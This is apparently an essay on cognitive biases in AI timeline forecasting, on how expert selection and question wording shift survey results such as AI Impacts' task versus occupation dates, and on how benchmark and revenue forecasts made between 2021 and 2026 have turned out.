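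Scenarios about AI are often full of such reasons. Suppose that a story in which AI comes to do most human work has eight steps, including larger data centers, a better training method and a government that doesn't interfere. If each step has an 80% chance given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A reader who finds every step likely may well conclude that the story is likely too. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which most people made a similar error, preferring to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, rather than once from a bag that was half red.

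Yudkowsky admitted that he had once claimed a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018. By 2008 this looked to him like "complete gibberish", the product of overly detailed scenarios and numbers with no clear source. He rejected the forecast 17 years before the range ended because he had claimed to know too much.

A detailed scenario can be a useful guide to the general pace of AI progress even if its details have a low joint probability. *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 account of very fast progress, was bound to get some particulars wrong. Yet Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

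### The multiple-stage fallacy

Breaking an event into steps can also make it look far less likely than it is. Yudkowsky first called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" and later the multiple-stage fallacy. In the main example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, according to the article *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's numbers implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

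Silver probably made the mistake of judging the later stages by how the race looked in August 2015. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so the estimates for the remaining stages should rise. The same applies to AI. Suppose the eight steps in the earlier scenario depend on whether research keeps moving quickly, which has a 50% chance. Each step has a 98% chance of success if research does keep moving quickly and a 62% chance if it doesn't, for an overall chance of 80%. The chance that all eight succeed is about 44%, because the steps tend to succeed together. A forecaster who multiplied the eight separate estimates would get 17%.

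Another mistake is to treat one route to an outcome as the only one. If three independent routes each have a 17% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 43%. An argument that AI can't reach some ability without a new kind of chip is only as strong as the evidence that no other method would work.

People who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to underestimate the probability of an outcome that requires several steps. They have learned to distrust high probabilities, so they may assign 80% to a step that should get 95%. This does little harm for a single step, but over eight steps it lowers the probability that all of them happen from 66% to 17%.

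*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests in its title that an argument can also go wrong in the other direction. Someone who wants an outcome to seem likely can list many ways it might happen and give each a probability that is small but too high. If eight independent routes each have a 3% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 22%, but rounding each up to 10% raises it to 57%.

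Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer, 17%, if all eight steps are necessary and the forecaster has judged each one on the assumption that the earlier ones happened. Such conditional probabilities are hard to estimate honestly, so anyone who gets a tiny number from a long chain should also estimate the probability of the final outcome directly and find out why the two figures differ.

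### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study that Yudkowsky describes, Roger Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students when they realistically expected to submit their theses, and when they would submit them if everything went as badly as possible. The students took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than their realistic predictions and 7 days longer than their worst-case predictions. A year later, Buehler and colleagues asked students for dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

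A project usually needs a series of things to go right, and Tversky and Kahneman attributed late projects to people's tendency to overestimate the chance that a chain of likely steps will all succeed. Planners also seem to picture everything going smoothly. In a study from 2000, people's "best guess" predictions were indistinguishable from their "best case" ones. The usual remedy is the outside view, which means forecasting from how long similar projects took.

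In AI, this bias should be clearest when developers predict what their own systems will soon do. Todd's review is consistent with this, finding that things company leaders said would happen in six months generally took six to 18. But announcing early dates can also attract investors and staff, so the delays don't prove that leaders misjudged how long the work would take.

It is less clear that the planning fallacy applies to AI progress as a whole. Several companies are working toward the same abilities, and most forecasters care about when the first one succeeds. If five companies each have an independent 30% chance of reaching some ability by 2030, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. Real companies use similar methods and buy the same chips, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 30% unless they all succeeded or failed together. A forecaster who has watched every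 company miss its deadlines could therefore be wrong to add the same delay to forecasts for the whole field.

### Underestimating exponential growth

Something grows exponentially if it increases by the same percentage in every period. During the first wave of Covid-19, Schonger and Sele (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021) tested how well people understand such growth. They asked 227 Swiss university students, none of them in science or mathematics programs, to imagine a country with 974 cases of a disease. One group read that cases were growing by 26% a day and guessed, without a calculator, how many there would be in 30 days. The answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000, which would be correct for growth of about 9.5% a day. The other group read that cases were doubling every three days, which is the same rate, and their median guess was 256,000.

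Knowing about the bias did not stop most of the students from showing it. More than four in five in each group thought that most of the others had guessed too low, yet 90% of the first group and 67% of the second guessed too low themselves. Seeing more of the trend doesn't seem to help either, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. A direct reminder can help somewhat. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports that, in a March 2020 experiment, people perceived the spread of the virus differently after reading that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this.

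*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth, and cites a trend of capabilities doubling every seven months. It does not test whether people misjudge that trend. If they do, the Swiss experiment suggests that they would judge it better if it were described as doubling every seven months rather than as growing by 228% a year.

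Benchmark scores add a complication because they can't go above 100%. Todd admits to once missing that a rise from 2% to 4% can be the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. Someone who thinks in percentage points sees the first rise as a gain of two points and expects a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

No score can keep doubling for long, so a better rule is often to double the odds, meaning the number of questions solved for each question failed. A score of 2% is 2 solved for every 98 failed. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles those odds, and so does going from 10% to 20%, but at the top of the scale a doubling only takes a score from 80% to 89%. Many benchmarks follow a curve like this because most of their questions are of middling difficulty. A steadily improving model solves a few easy questions first, then a great many in the middle, and then slows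 down on the hardest. Here is how three forecasters would extend the same early rise from 2% to 4%:

| Periods from the start | Adding 2 points each time | Doubling the score | Doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 14% |
| 4 | 10% | 32% | 25% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% | 40% |
| 6 | 14% | impossible | 57% |

Todd's admission is the most direct evidence that this bias has affected an AI forecast. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected the mistake and stopped forecasting midway between two trends, and Todd's later forecasts were more accurate. But this is one forecaster's account of their own errors, and because the two changes came at once, it is unclear how much either one mattered.

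Correcting for the bias also assumes that growth is exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and found that the steepest part had already passed by February 2026. Later results don't fit that finding well. Todd reports that models could complete three-hour tasks with 80% success by April and seemed on course for six hours by the end of the year. That would add as much in eight months as in all the years before, which should not happen once the steepest part has passed. Still, Ge and colleagues mainly wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they are right that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one.

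### Overconfident pessimism

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for 50 years. They flew in 1903. Muehlhauser used this story to illustrate "overconfident pessimism". Scientists would agree with him that the future is very hard to predict, and then state confidently that some difficult technology was more than 50 years away. But if they knew so little about the future, they could not rule out the technology arriving within 50 years.

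Muehlhauser thought Wright was so close to the problem that he mistook his own failure to see a solution for evidence that flight was far off. Pessimism can also be mistaken for caution. A scientist who says AI will not arrive for a century may feel that they are declining to speculate, although this is a strong prediction.

Ignorance should widen an interval in both directions. Suppose a forecaster's median for some development is 40 years away, with a 90% interval from 20 to 80 years. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale where each doubling of the wait is an equal step, they see about a 1 in 2,000 chance that it will come within ten years. If they then decide they know much less than they thought, and widen the interval to between 5 and 320 years without moving the median, that chance rises to about 14%. The forecaster now has reason to plan for early arrival, despite having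 learned nothing new about AI.

Mathematics provides a recent example of pessimism about AI. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Yet Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

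But a late median doesn't show overconfidence by itself, since a researcher could have answered 2054 and still assigned a fair probability to the next few years. Muehlhauser originally charged the scientists with overconfidence as well as inconsistency, but he withdrew the first charge because he didn't know how their other predictions had turned out. Famous failures like Wright's are also a biased sample, because people enjoy retelling them and seldom mention someone who correctly said that an invention was a long way off.

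### Gigerenzer's objection and the direction of error

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that research on biases makes people look more foolish than they are. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* examines one of his arguments, that many biases disappear when experimenters ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. For example, far fewer people make the mistake about Linda when they are asked how many of 100 women like her are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had found this themselves, and that the errors in the original format were still real. Similarly, the people in Teigen and Jørgensen's study were more realistic about their intervals when they considered how many of the intervals would be right.

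Thinking in frequencies can help AI forecasters with some questions. Someone forecasting a benchmark can ask on how many of the last 20 benchmarks scores rose 30 points in a year. But AI will match people at nearly everything for the first time only once, so forecasters have no group of similar events to count. Even if Gigerenzer is right about frequencies, his remedy is hardest to use on the broadest questions about AI.

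Gigerenzer also defends heuristics as good tools when they suit the situation. Tversky and Kahneman disagree with him less than it seems, since they called heuristics "quite useful" in general. Expecting little to change is a sensible rule for many questions about politics, because most governments survive most years, but a poor one for a benchmark on which scores double every few months. This may help explain why, in Todd's review, superforecasters, whose habits had earned them excellent records on other kinds of questions, underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

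Gigerenzer also complains that heuristics such as availability are too vague. With AI, for example, availability can explain a forecast that was too low or one that was too high. Memories of a weak chatbot may make people expect too little, but the news may make them expect too much. Yudkowsky describes research in which people's errors about causes of death closely tracked how often two newspapers reported them. Newspapers are also more likely to report a new AI record than a task on which AI has stopped improving. Films can have a similar effect, and Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* movies as though they were documentaries.

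Anchoring can make forecasts too low or too high, depending on whether the forecaster starts from this year's score or from a chief executive's bold prediction. Growth charts can also bias forecasts in either direction. *Is my visualization better than yours?* describes an experiment in which people underestimated future growth when the chart had an ordinary scale, but overestimated it when the scale was logarithmic, meaning that each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount.

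A forecaster can't tell from a list of biases whether to move an AI timeline earlier or later. Someone who expects fast progress can accuse skeptics of not understanding exponential growth, and the skeptics can answer by citing the conjunction and planning fallacies. Yudkowsky warned that any uncomfortable idea will seem to match some known bias. He cited experiments in which politically knowledgeable people were more prone to biased reasoning, because they had more facts to use against arguments they disliked. He advised finding an opponent's factual errors before diagnosing their psychology. Yudkowsky also wrote that "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve", referring to how fast a machine's intelligence might grow.

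Knowing about biases is more useful for finding gaps in a forecast than for telling whether it is too high or too low. It can prompt forecasters to try a current model, ask which steps in a scenario are necessary, or redraw a chart on another scale. To learn which way they usually err, forecasters have to compare their forecasts with results. Todd could have blamed the early forecasts on any of several biases, but only the benchmark scores showed that they were too low.

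## How the choice of experts and the wording of questions change the answer

A collection of forecasts can mislead even when each forecaster reasons well, because the results depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. Changing either can move the typical predicted date for human-level AI by decades.

### Selection among experts

People who expect AI to succeed soon have more reason to work on it. Suppose a group of equally well-informed students differ only in temperament, and half expect human-level AI in 20 years and half in 60. Their average forecast is 40 years. If the hopeful students are three times as likely to become AI researchers, the average forecast within the field will be 30 years. If hopeful researchers are also twice as likely to publish a prediction, the average published forecast will be about 26 years, even though no individual's forecast has changed.

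AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, tried to estimate the size of this effect from MIRI's collection of public predictions. The median prediction from people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. Those researchers gave dates several decades earlier than people outside the field. AI Impacts treated these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias. Part of each gap could exist because optimists leave the outside group and make it too pessimistic, but that group is much larger, so losing a few optimists should hardly change its average. Since most published predictions come from insiders, AI Impacts concluded that they are probably too early, by something on the order of decades.

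The evidence for that figure is limited because the collection's statements since 2000 came from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 other people. Insiders may also give earlier dates because they know more, and AI Impacts acknowledged that this was hard to rule out. Recent experience gives the insiders some support. The AI experts in Todd's review underestimated progress but were more accurate than the superforecasters. Moving the experts' forecasts later to correct for optimism would have made them less accurate.

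The gap between insiders and outsiders is still large. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic, but only 39% of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic's staff see new models early, but they also chose to work there and benefit if the company succeeds, and the survey can't separate these influences. More than half of the staff also thought AI could take over at least four-fifths of their own work by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. This is weaker evidence of a difference in optimism, because the two groups have different jobs.

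Experts also disagree with one another. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The results of a survey of AI experts will therefore depend on whether the organizers recruit at universities or at companies. But people closer to the technology don't always give the earliest dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks sooner than experts did.

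### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

The best-known study of old AI timelines is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI.

To compare AI predictions, Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint. If they named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. Some people had predicted a partial AI or a superintelligent one, and he used their dates without adjustment. He also had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date. He then labeled each forecaster an expert or a non-expert, counting both AI researchers and software developers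 as experts.

Experts' predictions commonly differed from one another by 50 years. Experts also tended to place AI about as far in the future as non-experts did. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added no visible value and that everyone should be far more uncertain about AI timelines.

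Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. According to the "Maes-Garreau law", people predict that AI will arrive just before their own death, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the claim. The other joke is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make the work seem important but too far off to embarrass the forecaster. About a third of the experts' predictions clustered at 16 to 25 years, which supports this, though Armstrong and Sotala called the evidence weak.

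A forecaster can reasonably repeat "20 years" year after year. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will put the median 20 years away, and if AI doesn't arrive, they will have reason to say the same next year. Repeating the answer is suspicious only if the forecaster claims to see steady progress toward a known goal, because the estimate should then shrink.

The data set has other limits. It records a prediction of "2020 to 2060" as 2040, the same as a confident prediction of 2040, so it can't show whether people's intervals were too narrow. One person made all the judgment calls, although Armstrong and Sotala published the data and invited readers to make their own. The predictions also come only from people who chose to publish one, and they refer to several levels of AI.

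The comparison with failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction made in 1980 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 32 years away, so the failed predictions had to be fairly short-range. Two groups can also favor the same time frame without being equally accurate, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted that the experts might still be more accurate. The disagreement among experts is better evidence for their conclusion, because two predictions 50 years apart can't both be nearly right.

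Armstrong and Sotala saw no difference between experts and non-experts in their collection of forecasts. AI Impacts found gaps of decades between groups in the same collection, probably mainly because it divided the forecasters more finely. In samples this small, the result can depend on who counts as an expert.

### Every task or every occupation

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking a defined group the same questions. AI Impacts has done this since 2016 with researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people, about 15% of those contacted.

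The survey's organizers tried to keep people's opinions from affecting who took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and many respondents received $50. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were still only 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. Having too few of them would make the survey's dates slightly too late. However, no survey of AI researchers can undo the selection that happened when people decided whether to enter the field.

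Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions told people to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. These are the years by which the pooled forecasts, which combine everyone's answers, gave a 50% chance:

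| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecasts for occupations were 69 years later than those for tasks in 2023, and more than 60 years later in every survey. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation better. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expected AI to surpass people at everything and then make little difference for several generations.

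Few of the experts were comparing the date for tasks with the date for occupations. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the gap between the dates must come from the questions rather than from who answered them. They don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have estimated when companies would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

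### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half received fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave the chance that it would happen within each. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the median answers:

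| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, people who named a year put the 50% point 20 years away, but those who named a probability didn't reach 50% until 40 years. Grace and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave 17 and 34 years, the same ratio. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight because nobody knows which form of the question gets more accurate answers.

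The effect appears in questions about single occupations as well as questions about all human work. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to replace retail salespeople. Among respondents asked for the probability by a given year, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. Among those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier. The periods in the question may act as anchors, since someone who sees "40 years" on the form could take it as a hint that the change might reasonably take 40 years.

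### Whether respondents have a stable distribution in mind

Someone who already had a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI would answer both forms of the question by reading points off the same curve. Half of the people who named a year put the 50% point for tasks within 20 years. If the people who gave a probability held the same beliefs, their median for 20 years should have been at least 50%, but it was 30%. Chance is a poor explanation for this gap, because respondents were assigned at random, with hundreds in each group, and the gap has appeared in every survey.

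Many respondents therefore probably work out an answer when they see the question, and the wording affects that answer. Adamczewski allows that one could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. The survey can't show how inconsistent any one person is, because nobody answered both forms. A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues describe, found an even larger effect. College graduates' estimates of the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the form of the question. The estimates were much lower when people saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events.

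The median 10% and 90% points give an 80% interval of 5 to 50 years when the survey question asks about every task, and 40 to 100 years when it asks about every occupation. These are almost the same event, yet the intervals overlap only between 40 and 50 years. A forecaster who relies on one wording therefore needs a wider interval than the answers to it suggest.

The survey's charts can give a false impression of precision. The shaded band around the average curve is a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the survey measured researchers' average opinion. It would shrink almost to nothing if enough people responded, even if they knew little about the future. Adamczewski points out that a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover nearly the whole chart. When Adamczewski combined both questions and took the median forecast, the chance of full automation reached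 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Even the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048.

Changes between surveys are more informative than the forecast dates, because AI Impacts keeps the wording almost identical. Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers for tasks, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Even if they had no settled date in mind, researchers had evidently come to expect faster progress.

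AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and released the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that researchers once again expected advanced AI sooner than they had before. But they answered before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so the results were already an outdated guide to current opinion when they were released.

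### How wording gets lost in reporting

Readers often see only one of the survey's answers. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date from the question about tasks and did not mention that a similar question had produced a date 69 years later. The seventh gave both dates.

Rewording a question can also change what the answer means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" progress as the scenario closest to reality. The average answer was 23%, and the institute's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23%, if they expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute restored the original wording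 after a reader objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement.

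## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Benchmark questions leave less room for disputes over wording, and many forecasts on them had reached their resolution dates by late 2026. Most of these forecasts underestimated AI progress. The exceptions help show whether forecasters' intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which offered rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025.

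Three of the resolved questions were about scores on AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes:

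| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the probability a forecaster gave to a result at least that good, a calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions. On four independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about 4% of the time. But the same advances in language models raised all four results, and if the results had been perfectly correlated, those chances would be about 10% and 25%. The actual chances are somewhere in between, so the experts may have been unlucky, but bad luck is a less convincing explanation for the superforecasters' average.

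The participants overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and their accuracy had no clear link to their views on long-term risks. A sample of educated members of the public was much less accurate than either group.

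Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about quantities that change slowly and about unlikely events, which did not happen. A no-change rule predicts poorly for benchmarks that rise every year, so its success probably came from other questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

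### Wrong width and wrong center

An interval can miss because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place, and the hit rate alone doesn't reveal which. Suppose the quantities being forecast vary along a bell curve. One forecaster centers their 90% intervals correctly but makes them half as wide as they should be. Another gives intervals of the right width but sets them 1.42 standard deviations too low. Over many questions, their records would look like this:

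| | Right center, half the proper width | Right width, center too low |
|---|---|---|
| Result inside the interval | 59% | 59% |
| Result above the interval | 20.5% | 41% |
| Result below the interval | 20.5% | 0.1% |
| Result above the forecaster's median | 50% | 92% |

The two forecasters have the same hit rate but need different corrections, because the first misses equally on both sides while almost all of the second's misses are outcomes above the interval. The second could reach a 90% hit rate by making every interval about 64% wider, but moving the intervals up would achieve the same rate and keep them as narrow as they were.

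AI results tend to be correlated, so even a forecaster whose intervals are usually well placed can miss in the same direction several times in one year. Misses in the same direction over several years are better evidence that the intervals are centered too high or too low.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021, the research group of Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. On MATH, where the best score was then 6.9%, they expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the actual score was about 68%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, found that both results were in the far tails of the forecasts. The MATH result came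 out on the day the question resolved, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

Progress in recognizing actions in videos was also somewhat faster than the forecasters expected. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of robustness, in which models classify images altered to cause errors. The forecasters had given both results a reasonable probability.

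The forecasts missed partly because Hypermind limited how spread out they could be. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result without that limit. On MATH, however, he was about 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a MATH forecast without the limit. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% in 2026, but AI reached 50.3% four years earlier.

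One reader of Steinhardt's review thought the forecasters had good reason to give wider intervals, since few people had yet tried to improve on the first MATH scores. Scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. The reader admitted that the case for wider intervals was easier to see in hindsight.

Steinhardt entered the next round in July 2022, forecasting the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of these forecasts. Metaculus forecasters did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU score was again far above their range. Their median MMLU forecast of 72.5% was too low, and known methods could probably have beaten it already, since Steinhardt had estimated that combining two published methods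 would give 74.2%.

Steinhardt also compared the tournament participants' forecasts of the 2024 scores. The AI experts left less room between their median and their 95th percentile than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were higher. In 2023 Steinhardt judged that the experts' forecasts looked better, using newer Metaculus forecasts as a stand-in for the results. The experts did turn out to have given the actual scores more probability, because their more accurate medians more than made up for their narrower ranges.

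### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some groups that expected rapid progress have done well. The survey of forecasts for 2025 drew 421 people, mostly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
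|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
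| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and one was too high. The respondents' revenue forecasts were much less accurate and too low, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

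The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since 2025, have underestimated the pace of AI progress on several questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists and staff at leading AI companies. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score in 2030 was 75%, but according to Todd, the best score was already 94% by September 2026. Most panelists also expected models to reach three-hour software tasks by the end of the year, and models did so in April.

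In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would have about a 5% chance of solving five or more of the 15, and the question counts the best score of any model, so luck may have played a part. But Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

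As a member of the panel, Todd mostly forecast faster progress than others did. Even Todd's prediction of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 was higher than most. Todd expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by then, also well above the average panelist's forecast. Todd predicted that AI could complete six-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine hours, and that forecast seemed on course in October. The share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 was 5.7%, which was also within Todd's interval, while most forecasters had expected 4%.

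Revenue is the only area where Todd may have been too optimistic. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, though Todd expected the result to fall inside the forecast interval. The superforecasters had predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by that date, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd counts three forecasts whose intervals contained the outcome and two misses, both of which predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd doesn't state what probability the intervals were meant to have. In its early surveys, the panel asked for 25th and 75th percentiles, which make a 50% interval. Three hits out of five is a normal result for 50% intervals but would be poor for 90% intervals, since a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer only about 8% of the time. Some of these questions don't resolve until the end of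 December, so the count could still change.

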